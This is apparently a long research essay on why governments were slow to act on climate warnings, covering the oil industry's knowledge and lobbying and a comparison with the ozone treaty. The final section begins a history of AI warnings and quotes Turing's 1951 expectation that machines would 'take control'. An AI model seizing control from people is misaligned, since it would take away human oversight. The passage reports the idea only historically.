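Many historians blame the delay on coal and oil companies. These companies knew of the danger early, and from 1989 they organised against limits on emissions. They probably helped to defeat several American climate policies. They had much less to do with the delay before 1988, when there was hardly any climate policy to oppose.

### What the oil companies knew

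The oil industry learned of the 1965 report to President Johnson almost at once. Frank Ikard, president of the industry's main US trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), told its annual meeting that year that carbon dioxide might cause "marked changes in climate" by 2000, according to DeSmog's *'Time is Running Out,' American Petroleum Institute Chief Said in 1965 Speech*.

In 1968 two scientists at the Stanford Research Institute, Elmer Robinson and R. C. Robbins, reviewed air pollution for the American Petroleum Institute. Inside Climate News' *CO2’s Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry’s Radar* reports that they advised the institute that carbon dioxide deserved as much concern as smog and soot, but they did not describe an emergency. In a passage quoted by Grist, they expected noticeable warming if carbon dioxide kept rising, and thought major changes,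 including to the polar ice caps, could follow "over the next several hundred years". Revelle's group had told the president much the same in 1965.

Exxon went further and paid for its own research. In 1977 one of its scientists, James Black, showed the company's management committee a graph of projected warming from carbon dioxide, which would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon then hired researchers to measure how much of the gas the ocean absorbs and others to build climate models. Ed Garvey, who took the ocean measurements, said the company never tried to steer his team's work, according to Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*.

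### How accurate were Exxon's forecasts?

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, January 2023) compared the company's forecasts with the warming that followed. The three researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, nearly always with academic co-authors. The other four came from outside research that Exxon's scientists had relayed.

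The three researchers tested each projection in two ways:

1. **Warming per decade.** They fitted a straight line to the projected temperatures and another to the observed ones, usually up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the two slopes was statistically indistinguishable from zero.
2. **Warming for a given amount of heating.** A good climate model can give a bad forecast if people burn more or less fuel than expected. To allow for this, they divided the warming by the extra heating. For carbon dioxide alone, the heating in watts per square metre is 5.35 × ln(C/C₀), where C₀ is the starting level of the gas and C the later one. A rise from 340 to 410 ppm, for example, adds 1 watt.

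The published share of accurate projections, 63 to 83 percent, depends on the test of accuracy and on how one counts the projections. Some of Exxon's graphs showed high, middle and low scenarios, which can count as three projections or as one.

| Test | Each scenario counted separately | Each graph or table counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 of 16 (63 percent) | 10 of 12 (83 percent) |
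| Warming for a given amount of heating | 12 of 16 (75 percent) | 9 of 12 (75 percent) |

The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade. Eighteen academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19 °C.

A projection with wide error bars passes the test more easily, as Supran and colleagues acknowledge. Five of the 16 projections date from 1994 or later, so they are not evidence of what Exxon knew in the 1980s. But the older ones include an internal 1982 forecast that 600 ppm of carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.3 °C more than 450 ppm would. That implies a climate sensitivity of about 3.1 °C (1.3 ÷ log₂(600 ÷ 450)), almost exactly the Charney group's best estimate.

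Exxon spokesman Todd Spitler replied that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". He said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its researchers had produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications. He also complained that some critics had misrepresented the company's position (Fortune, 2023).

Spitler's reply is a good answer to the charge that Exxon hid a discovery. In 1985, the US Department of Energy published the projection that scored highest on warming per decade, by Martin Hoffert and Exxon's Brian Flannery. The government already had the Charney report, which gave a similar estimate of warming. If Exxon had released every internal memo in 1982, officials would have learned little about the climate, though the public might have found a warning from an oil company more persuasive.

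The reply does not address the charge that Exxon contradicted its own scientists. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 ppm of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450 ppm, although the company's scientists had compared the two in 1982.

Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have an interest in the dispute. Both have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, and a law firm that represents several of the plaintiffs paid Oreskes for three and a half hours of consulting in 2017. The firm had no part in the study. This interest is more relevant to what the three researchers write about Exxon's motives than to their assessment of its forecasts, which others can check against public temperature records.

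### The campaign against the science

In 1988, the year of Hansen's testimony, an internal Exxon memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect. The next year, oil companies and other businesses opposed to climate policy formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lasted until 2002. William O'Keefe, a senior American Petroleum Institute official, later became its chairman.

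The coalition intensified its campaign after the IPCC reported a "discernible" human influence on climate in 1995. In 1996 it accused the panel of "scientific cleansing". *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) describes how O'Keefe wrote in the *Washington Post* in 1997 that scientists still could not distinguish human-made warming from natural variation, and attributed this view to the IPCC. Mobil bought space in the *New York Times* to question whether greenhouse gases were linked to warming. Before the Kyoto talks, the API and other groups spent $13 million on a campaign telling Americans that a treaty would "raise the cost of just about everything".

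In 1995 the coalition's own technical advisers wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied", according to a 2009 report by Andrew Revkin in the *New York Times*. They also drafted a section explaining why the sceptics' theories were unconvincing, but the coalition dropped it.

Some of the sceptics' arguments came from the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank in Washington. William Nierenberg, who had chaired the Academy's 1983 study, co-founded it in 1984 with the physicists Robert Jastrow and Frederick Seitz to defend President Reagan's missile defence plan. They turned to climate in 1989. Oreskes and Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* that the founders were Cold War anti-communists who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. If so, they would probably have opposed climate policy even without oil-company money. The industry still found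 them useful, and O'Keefe later ran the institute.

In a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, O'Keefe cited the institute's conclusion that the sun had controlled the climate over the past century and that the greenhouse effect had contributed less, "a few tenths of a degree". But the world had warmed by only 0.3 to 0.6 °C in total, so a few tenths could have been most of the warming.

### How the industry used economics

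The API also paid economists to estimate what climate policy would cost. In 1991 it commissioned the consulting firm Charles River Associates to study the Toronto target, a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions. The economist David Montgomery concluded that the cut would require a tax of $200 per ton of carbon, or about $55 per ton of carbon dioxide, and would make the American economy 1.7 percent smaller by 2020.

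This was a fairly modest loss, since an economy growing by 2.5 percent a year would reach the same size about eight months later. O'Keefe made the cost sound much more immediate in his 1992 letter, writing that merely stabilising emissions could reduce output by 2 percent in the late 1990s. He called Charles River Associates a research organisation and did not mention that the API had paid for the study.

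Montgomery and his colleagues produced similar studies for the next 25 years. For their 1997 report on a climate treaty, they worked in four steps:

1. They forecast emissions without a treaty, which rose by about 60 percent in developed countries by 2030.
2. They set a limit, such as a return to the 1990 level by 2010.
3. They calculated how expensive energy would have to become for people to use that much less of it. Clean energy could replace fossil fuels only at six times the price, or four times in a more optimistic case, and it never became any cheaper.
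4. They converted the higher energy prices into lost output and jobs.

The estimates were high partly because the economists assumed that clean energy would stay very expensive, and partly because they forecast such high emissions that large cuts would be needed. They also assumed that the economy was already working as well as it could, so any limit on emissions would have a cost. They did not estimate the value of avoiding climate damage or air pollution.

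Paul Bernstein, one of the economists, told Franta in 2017 that he considered the analyses sound but regretted that they covered only costs. He thought people should have used them to compare ways of reaching the same goal, and he objected when industry groups used them to argue for doing nothing. He believed the API knew in advance that the models would show a cost.

Franta, who has also advised on climate lawsuits, argues that these studies played a key role in weakening and defeating climate policy. He shows that politicians used them repeatedly. Senator Chuck Hagel cited the firm in 1997 in support of his resolution against a treaty like Kyoto, and Senator James Inhofe cited it against successive bills from 2004 to 2015. In 2017 Donald Trump relied on a study by Montgomery, Bernstein and others when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

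But politicians who quoted a study weren't necessarily persuaded by it. Inhofe, who had received $2.3 million in campaign contributions from oil and gas companies, would almost certainly have opposed the bills anyway. Even without the API's money, opponents of a treaty would have had alarming numbers to quote, because high estimates also came from outside the industry. In 1991 the Energy Department put the tax needed for a 20 percent cut at $500 per ton, two and a half times Montgomery's figure. In 1998 the government's Energy Information Administration estimated that meeting the Kyoto target could require a carbon price of $67 to $348 per ton, depending on how much of the cut was made domestically.

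### Did lobbying change votes?

*The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018) estimates how much organisations spent lobbying Congress on climate change from 2000 to 2016. Brulle searched lobbyists' mandatory reports for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade", and counted each sector's spending as climate lobbying in proportion to the share of its reports that matched. The total was just over $2 billion, or 3.9 percent of all spending on federal lobbying. Electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil-fuel companies $370 million and transport companies $252 million. Together with general business associations, these sectors outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

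The main bills in this period would have set up cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit.

| Congress | Climate lobbying (2016 dollars) | What happened to the main bill |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | $58 million | The Senate rejected it, 55 to 43 |
| 2005–2006 | $93 million | The Senate rejected it, 60 to 38 |
| 2007–2008 | $443 million | Senate Republicans blocked it |
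| 2009–2010 | $716 million | The House passed it, 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it |

Spending was highest when a bill came closest to becoming law, probably because companies spend more when they expect Congress to act. The totals therefore can't show whether the money worked. They also include spending by companies on both sides. Utilities with many gas-fired power stations expected to gain from the 2009 bill and lobbied for it, while those that relied on coal lobbied against it. Some companies belonged to coalitions on both sides.

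Brulle didn't try to measure the effect of lobbying on votes. He cites Baumgartner and colleagues' study of 98 policy issues, which found that the side with more money did not consistently win. The study also found a strong bias towards keeping existing policy, which favours companies that only need to stop a bill.

Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated the effect of lobbying on the 2009 bill in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019). They used share prices and a betting market to work out which companies investors expected to gain or lose from the bill, and compared this with each company's lobbying spending. Spending by the expected losers was more effective than spending by the expected winners. They calculated that lobbying had reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent. The result depends on their model of how lobbying works, but it is better evidence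 than the spending totals. It also suggests that the bill would have had only a little more than an even chance without any lobbying.

The industry may have mattered more in 1993, when President Clinton proposed an energy tax. The API and its allies spent millions on a campaign that threatened the re-election of Democratic senators in closely divided states. The tax failed because it was one senator short of the support it needed, so even a small influence could have decided the result. But that senator, David Boren, represented an oil state and had reason to oppose the tax even without the campaign.

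Lobbying is a weaker explanation for the Senate's 95 to 0 vote in July 1997 against a treaty like Kyoto, because companies did not need to win over a majority that large. Many senators objected to exempting developing countries, and so did the United Mine Workers, a trade union with its own reasons to protect coal.

The most direct evidence of influence is a memo the State Department prepared in 2001 for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition. It told the coalition's members that President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol partly because of their input. Officials may have been flattering the coalition, and the protocol had almost no chance in the Senate anyway. Still, the memo shows that the White House had listened to the coalition.

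The direct effect of that decision on emissions was fairly small. If the United States had met its Kyoto target entirely through domestic cuts, it would have emitted roughly 4.8 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year from 2008 to 2012 instead of about 5.6 billion. The difference is about 2.5 percent of world emissions. The indirect effect could have been much larger, because American participation would have put pressure on other countries and created a bigger market for clean energy. Nobody can measure this effect reliably.

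### How the parties moved apart

In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, could promise action on global warming without offending his party. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright compared later Gallup polls in *A Widening Gap* (2008). In 1997, just under half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

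Politicians divided as well. Eight Republicans in the House voted for the 2009 cap-and-trade bill, and 44 Democrats voted against it. No Republican in either house voted for the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022.

The industry and its allies encouraged this split. Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group that the oil businessmen Charles and David Koch helped to found, asked candidates to sign a pledge against climate taxes. By 2013 about 400 federal and state officeholders had signed it. The pledge made it politically riskier for them to vote for a carbon tax later, although many signers probably already opposed one.

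Ordinary party politics also contributed. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the debate over Kyoto in late 1997, when Clinton was promoting a treaty and the industry was advertising against one. Average opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved further apart. People seem to have followed politicians they trusted. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula reached a similar conclusion in *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018). They found that news reports on climate change featured politicians much more often than organised sceptics, so voters could easily see which party supported action. Al Gore, the best-known climate campaigner, had been Clinton's vice president.

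### Did countries with less coal and oil act sooner?

Countries with few fossil-fuel companies did not consistently act much earlier than others, as we would expect if those companies had caused most of the delay. Finland and Sweden, which produce almost no coal, oil or gas, were among the first to tax carbon, but so was Norway, a major oil producer. Germany, with a large coal industry, adopted a national goal in 1990 of cutting carbon dioxide by 25 percent by 2005. Japan imports nearly all its fuel, yet it joined the United States in refusing a deadline at Noordwijk in 1989.

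Japan had few fossil-fuel producers but many companies that used fossil fuels, including steelmakers and carmakers. The carbon-tax exemptions for industry in Nordic countries suggest that such companies can oppose a carbon tax as strongly as an oil company can.

Fossil-fuel wealth seems to make climate science more partisan. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2018) surveyed people in 25 countries and found that the link between conservative views and doubt about climate change was strongest in the United States and tended to be stronger in countries with high emissions per person. This fits the view that industries with the most to lose helped make the subject political, although countries with high emissions also have more to argue about.

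The American campaigns explain even less of the growth in emissions outside the United States. China's coal use drove much of the increase after 2000. The Chinese government wanted cheap electricity for a growing economy, and industry advertising in American newspapers was unlikely to affect that choice.

### The argument over *Losing Earth*

Nathaniel Rich's *Losing Earth*, which filled an issue of the *New York Times Magazine* in August 2018, argued that the world had its best chance to stop climate change between 1979 and 1989. In Rich's account, Exxon and other companies were making honest efforts to understand the problem, the industry had not yet organised against climate policy, and many Republicans were open to such policy. He blamed the failure on human nature, arguing that people find it hard to make sacrifices for a distant future.

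Critics objected to Nathaniel Rich's "Losing Earth" as soon as it appeared. In *The Atlantic*, Robinson Meyer argued that Rich had excused Republicans and the fossil-fuel industry. In *The Intercept*, Naomi Klein blamed the political ideas of the time. She argued that governments in the late 1980s were deregulating industry and cutting public spending, so the warning came when they were least willing to act on it.

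Rich is mostly right about the timing, but the industry did play down the danger before 1988. Franta shows in another article how the API did this in a 1980 publication. The API gave the impression that scientists saw no serious threat from fossil fuels, and credited the astronomer Carl Sagan with reassurance he had not given. It also quoted an international study of coal, which had concluded that concern about carbon dioxide did "not justify delaying the expansion of coal use". But independent scientists were giving fairly similar advice. JASON had opposed far-reaching action in 1979, and Schelling's panel thought in 1980 that there was time to learn more.

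The Reagan administration also made progress less likely by cutting solar power research and promoting coal, mainly because it wanted less government and more domestic energy. President Carter had promoted coal too. There is little evidence that companies had to persuade either president to ignore carbon dioxide.

But Rich overstates how close governments came to acting, both at Noordwijk and earlier in the decade. Most of the decade had passed before any large meeting of experts proposed a limit on emissions. His critics make a similar mistake if they assume the industry's opponents had a policy ready to pass in the early 1980s.

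Human nature is also a poor explanation, because it can't account for differences between countries. Swedes are presumably no better than Americans at imagining the distant future, but their parliament voted for a carbon tax and the US Congress did not. The countries differed in their institutions, existing taxes and the strength of the opposition, and Meyer and Klein wanted Rich to examine these factors.

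Oreskes and Conway have a much stronger case from 1989 onward. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff who opposed a deadline at Noordwijk, had a Marshall Institute report to support his doubts about the climate models. They say the institute's founders briefed White House staff on the report that year. Sununu was an engineer with his own views on the models, so he may not have needed persuading. No one has shown that the institute influenced the other governments that refused the deadline.

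## Why was the ozone warning acted on sooner?

In 1974 two chemists warned that a family of industrial gases could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main ones. Ozone is a good test of explanations for the climate delay because the two problems have much in common. Both involve gases that stay in the air for decades or longer, and no country could solve either problem alone. In both cases, most of the expected harm was in the future, and companies argued that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. None of these features is enough on its own to prevent a treaty, since governments still agreed to the Montreal Protocol.

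### From spray cans to a treaty

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a cycle:

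1. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
2. A free oxygen atom then releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times. Three years earlier, scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer and estimated that losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year.

Americans responded quickly to the warning, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Shoppers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". But in 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency didn't have to wait for proof of damage. In 1978 the US, which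 had been using nearly half of the world's supply of CFCs, banned them in most spray cans.

UNEP had been working on the problem since 1975, as Franz notes, but European governments refused to copy the American ban. Progress also stopped in Washington after Ronald Reagan's election. In 1982, members of the American delegation to the ozone talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The United States began to support international controls in 1983, when it asked other countries to adopt its aerosol ban. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research but set no limits.

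The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by 50 percent from 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988).

| Step | Ozone, with years since Molina and Rowland's paper (1974) | Carbon dioxide, with years since the Charney report (1979) |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty without binding limits | 1985 (11 years) | 1992 (13 years) |
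| Agreement on binding limits | 1987 (13 years) | 1997 (18 years) |
| Treaty with limits in force | 1989 (15 years) | 2005 (26 years) |

Molina and Rowland's paper came 13 years before the Montreal Protocol, the same gap as between the Charney report and the UN climate convention. But the climate convention was much more like the Vienna Convention, which governments reached almost as slowly. Binding limits then took effect much sooner for CFCs, four years after the Vienna Convention, than for carbon dioxide, 13 years after the climate convention. Counting from the 1965 climate report would make the difference larger still, since nobody had warned about CFCs before 1974.

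### Did the ozone hole produce the treaty?

In May 1985, two months after countries adopted the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. This "ozone hole" grew to the size of the United States. If visible damage persuaded governments to act on ozone, the lack of it might explain why they were slower to act on warming, which nobody had clearly detected before 1988.

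The negotiators at Montreal knew that the hole existed but not what had caused it. Molina and Rowland's theory had not predicted such a large loss in one place, and researchers were also investigating the sun and the weather as possible causes. In *Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Conway acknowledge that scientists had no definitive proof against CFCs in April 1987. That June, the Domestic Policy Council's memo to Reagan, *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), discussed chemicals "believed capable of future depletion" and the harm that scientists' models predicted. NASA announced the crucial measurements from its flights over Antarctica two weeks after countries had signed the protocol. An international assessment by UNEP (1989) did not conclude until July 1989 that chemicals, mostly man-made, were primarily responsible for the hole.

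Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later said that the delegates had relied on models of global ozone loss and had not discussed the hole. Sunstein thinks the discovery transformed the politics of the talks because it was so vivid. Both men could be right, since a frightening discovery can make politicians more willing to sign a treaty even if the delegates never discuss it. DuPont's support for an international limit, announced in 1986, also followed the discovery. The hole had a clearer influence on the next agreement. In 1990, after scientists had established its cause, countries agreed in London to stop producing CFCs altogether by 2000.

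Governments therefore agreed to the first cuts without proof that CFCs had already done damage. The evidence was about as strong as it was for carbon dioxide in the late 1980s, when the basic theory was strong but scientists were still arguing about whether the resulting warming had been detected.

### The companies that could sell a replacement

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were well placed to make the substitutes. By 1986 American firms had made significant progress on these. CFCs were not especially profitable, and DuPont could expect to do well in a market for new chemicals. It wanted as many countries as possible to join a treaty, so that competitors could not move CFC production to countries that hadn't joined.

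A coal company, by contrast, owns mines that would be worth little if people stopped burning coal. It has no particular advantage in making solar panels or nuclear reactors, so other companies would get most of the new business.

Britain shows how much the interests of producers mattered. British people were also vulnerable to skin cancer, but Britain led the opposition to strict limits. CFC exports earned the country foreign currency, and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers, had great influence on the government. By 1990 ICI had recognised the commercial opportunity in substitutes, and Britain and the rest of the European Community supported a complete phase-out. New scientific evidence had also appeared by then, so ICI's change of mind was probably not the only reason for their support.

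The same governments, advised by the same scientists, accepted a much weaker limit on halons than on CFCs because halons were harder to replace, particularly for the armed forces. Halons are a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and weight for weight they destroy even more ozone than CFCs. The State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* from 1987 advised that "because of defense uses" the United States should seek only a freeze. The final protocol froze halon use from 1992 and required no cuts.

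But industry did not have all the substitutes ready in 1987, and regulation helped bring them about. The 1978 ban had already given American companies a reason to look for alternatives, and with a treaty they could expect customers around the world. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA under Reagan, told TIME that the president became especially supportive once it was clear that business was on board and that there was a market for alternatives.

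The ozone warning also faced organised sceptics. The physicist Fred Singer, who later became a prominent climate sceptic, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in April 1987 that the observed losses were "localized and temporary". Two years later he warned that substitutes might be "toxic, flammable, and corrosive", although manufacturers had not finished developing them. Singer failed to stop the treaty, perhaps because the largest producer no longer opposed limits. This suggests that campaigns to spread doubt work best when a powerful industry still has a reason to resist.

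### What was the treaty worth to the United States?

Reagan's cabinet disagreed about how strict the treaty should be. In *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Benedick (1987) told the deputy secretary of state that a meeting on 20 May had failed to resolve "deep agency divisions". The Domestic Policy Council's papers for that meeting called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous". But the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) reports that the Interior Department, the trade representative and the budget office tried to weaken the treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz blocked them, and Reagan overruled the opponents in his cabinet.

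The Council of Economic Advisers had given the treaty's supporters a strong argument. In *Ozone Background Paper*, Thomas Moore (1987) estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. He valued these lives at $1,328 billion after discounting, or about $1.3 million each. The controls would cost at most $13 billion by the higher of the EPA's estimates, so the benefits were about 100 times the costs. A further cut of 30 percent would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion.

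Benedick later called the council's study a major break in the dispute. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) also concluded that economic arguments played a significant role. But the United States had proposed cuts of up to 95 percent before Moore wrote his memo, so his figures helped American negotiators defend a position they already held.

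Official estimates also showed that the United States would gain even if no other country took part. Sunstein reproduces the EPA's figures, in 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7 percent | 10.4 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50 percent | 49 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
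| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |

Acting alone would barely change the ozone loss by 2100, because other countries would keep increasing their use of CFCs. But it would delay the loss long enough to prevent many cancers, and the benefits would still be about 65 times the costs.

These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions. Moore assumed that people would not change their behaviour, for example by staying out of the sun. Many of the deaths were also far in the future, so a higher discount rate would have greatly reduced the estimated value of preventing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, argues in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* that the EPA grossly overstated the danger and that nobody has measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light. The lack of a measured rise is weak evidence,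 since the treaty was meant to prevent one. The United States would still have gained by acting alone unless the EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of more than 65.

Later research also suggests that the benefits were large. Scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, the EPA and a consulting firm estimated that the protocol and its amendments will have prevented 443 million American cases of skin cancer by 2100, according to Kiowa County Press' *Have benefits protecting ozone layer been calculated*. This estimate isn't fully independent, because the EPA took part again.

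Sunstein contrasts these figures with influential estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, which suggested that the United States would lose overall even if every country complied. He concludes that perceived national costs and benefits mainly explain why the Montreal Protocol succeeded and Kyoto did not. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times*, replied that Sunstein had played down important differences between the two problems and relied too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. This criticism is strongest for climate, where estimates of the benefits vary enormously with the discount rate and with how economists value damage to other countries. But Sunstein's explanation requires only that officials believed Kyoto was a bad bargain, and many did.

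His argument does less to explain why the United States didn't adopt milder policies. Even if Kyoto's costs to the United States would have exceeded its benefits, the country could have adopted a low carbon tax.

### Poorer countries and trade

The Montreal Protocol let developing countries increase their CFC use up to a set level for ten years before they had to make cuts. India and China had argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90 percent of CFCs. Rich countries later set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to other chemicals.

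In March 1988 the US Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which let developing countries start cutting CFCs later than other countries. Nine years later the Senate voted 95 to 0 against a climate treaty that exempted developing countries, a condition similar to one the Montreal Protocol would not have met. The senators had some reason to treat the two cases differently, because developing countries still used few CFCs and the protocol set a date for them to begin cutting. Even so, the exemption alone can't explain why they objected so strongly to a treaty like Kyoto.

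The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. A country that stayed out could lose suppliers and customers. Sunstein thinks the threat of trade sanctions gave countries a strong incentive to comply. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable trade restrictions.

The people most at risk also differed. Skin cancer mainly threatened light-skinned people, many of whom lived in rich countries. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that those countries had so much to gain that they could afford to pay others to cooperate. Many of the people most vulnerable to warming are poor and can't pay the large emitters to burn less fuel.

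### Why energy was harder to change

The $21 billion cost of controlling CFCs was about half of one percent of what the American economy produced in 1985, and companies could spread it over many years. Montgomery's 1991 study for the American Petroleum Institute estimated that meeting the Toronto target would cost 1.7 percent of the economy by 2020. Even if that estimate was four times too high, the loss in a single year would nearly match the total expected cost of the CFC controls as a share of the economy.

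People used CFCs for fairly few purposes, and engineers could look for a replacement for each. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and powered nearly every industry. A shopper could buy a different deodorant the next week, but a power company could not replace a new coal plant that quickly, and its customers depended on electricity more than they had ever depended on spray cans.

The ozone treaty, like climate policy, had immediate costs and distant benefits, but the distance of the benefits did not prevent action when the immediate cost was low. The EPA counted deaths as far ahead as 2165, and some CFCs remain in the air for a century or more.

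### Free riding or conflict at home?

Many economists and political scientists attribute the delay in climate policy to free riding. A country pays the full cost of reducing its emissions but shares the benefit with the whole world, so each government would prefer that others reduce theirs.

A country that considers only its own interests will cut a tonne of carbon dioxide only if the cut costs less than the damage that tonne would do to the country itself. If a tonne does $50 of damage worldwide and the country suffers 10 percent of it, the country gains $5 from each tonne it cuts. It will refuse to pay $20 to avoid a tonne, although the world would be $30 better off. A treaty can solve this problem if it makes each country's cuts depend on cuts by the others. The United States did not face this problem with CFCs, since it would have gained by acting alone.

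In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews and found the evidence for the free-riding explanation surprisingly weak. If free riding were the main obstacle, they argue, governments would match each other's policies and do little until a treaty stopped others from free riding. They think conflict within countries between the winners and losers from climate policy explains more.

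The history of climate policy gives them some support. Finland taxed carbon before any climate treaty existed. Other industrial countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it, and no other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. President Clinton's energy tax failed because a senator from an oil state refused to support it.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment: Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, responded to this argument. The simple formula above shows one problem with it. The country in the example would make every cut that costs less than $5, with or without a treaty. If each tonne does the same damage whatever other countries emit, its best choice also doesn't depend on what they do. A free-riding country could therefore adopt a low carbon tax alone and ignore everyone else's policies, so the fact that countries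 did these things doesn't rule out free riding.

Evidence from public opinion for the free-riding account is mixed. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten countries with large emissions, testing whether one government's pledge to cut emissions made people in other countries want more ambitious policies. Unconditional pledges did, but pledges that depended on other countries' actions did not. People seem to care what other countries do, as the account suggests, but they don't respond to the conditional promises that should reassure them most. The experiments measured opinions, which governments may not follow.

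The ozone negotiations fit the domestic explanation well. The United States and Britain faced a similar danger and disagreed about the treaty mainly while their chemical companies had different interests. But domestic conflict and free riding often overlap. The Swedish manufacturers who got a discount on the carbon tax were a domestic group that stood to lose from the tax, and they had a good argument because other countries had not acted. Domestic conflict better explains which countries moved first, while free riding helps explain why even those countries protected their exporters.

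### Can people worry about a distant risk?

The psychologist Elke Weber offered another explanation in a 2006 article on why global warming did not yet scare people. She argued that worry depends more on feelings than on statistics, and that feelings come largely from personal experience. Few people had experienced anything they could clearly attribute to warming, and scientists described it in averages and probabilities. People therefore worried too little to demand action, even if they accepted the evidence.

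The ozone case counts against a simple version of this theory. CFCs and ultraviolet light are both invisible, and in 1975 nobody had experienced any harm from ozone depletion. The danger was a statistical increase in skin cancer, which already had other causes. American shoppers gave up their spray cans anyway, ten years before scientists reported the ozone hole.

Weber's theory can account for this if a new risk reminds people of something they already fear. Many people knew someone with skin cancer, and sunbathing was an ordinary part of summer. Officials and scientists encouraged people to connect ozone depletion with skin cancer. The December 1986 issue of the EPA Journal included articles titled "A Threat to Earth's Protective Shield" and "Skin Cancer: The Price for a Depleted Ozone Layer". Reagan had undergone surgery for skin cancer, and Shultz later guessed that this might have helped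 him understand the problem.

The theory fits Europe less well. Europeans could read about the same research and were no less afraid of cancer, but in most countries the public was fairly indifferent to ozone. Differences in news coverage and campaigning may explain this better than differences in how people think about risk.

Even in the United States, shoppers may have given up aerosol sprays as much because it cost them almost nothing as because they were afraid. Many Americans were also alarmed about warming in 1988, but they had no equally cheap way to stop using coal and oil.

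## How were warnings about AI received before 2023?

The first warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) concerned machines that nobody knew how to build, so people argued mostly about whether such machines were possible and how soon they might arrive. By contrast, chemical companies were already making CFCs when scientists warned about them in 1974. Until 2022, the experts who wrote official reports generally thought the danger from AI was remote. People who warned about AI usually asked for more research and rarely for laws.

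### The first warnings

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave one of the earliest warnings in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He thought that once machines could learn, they would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could improve by talking to one another. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but did not suggest how to prevent it.

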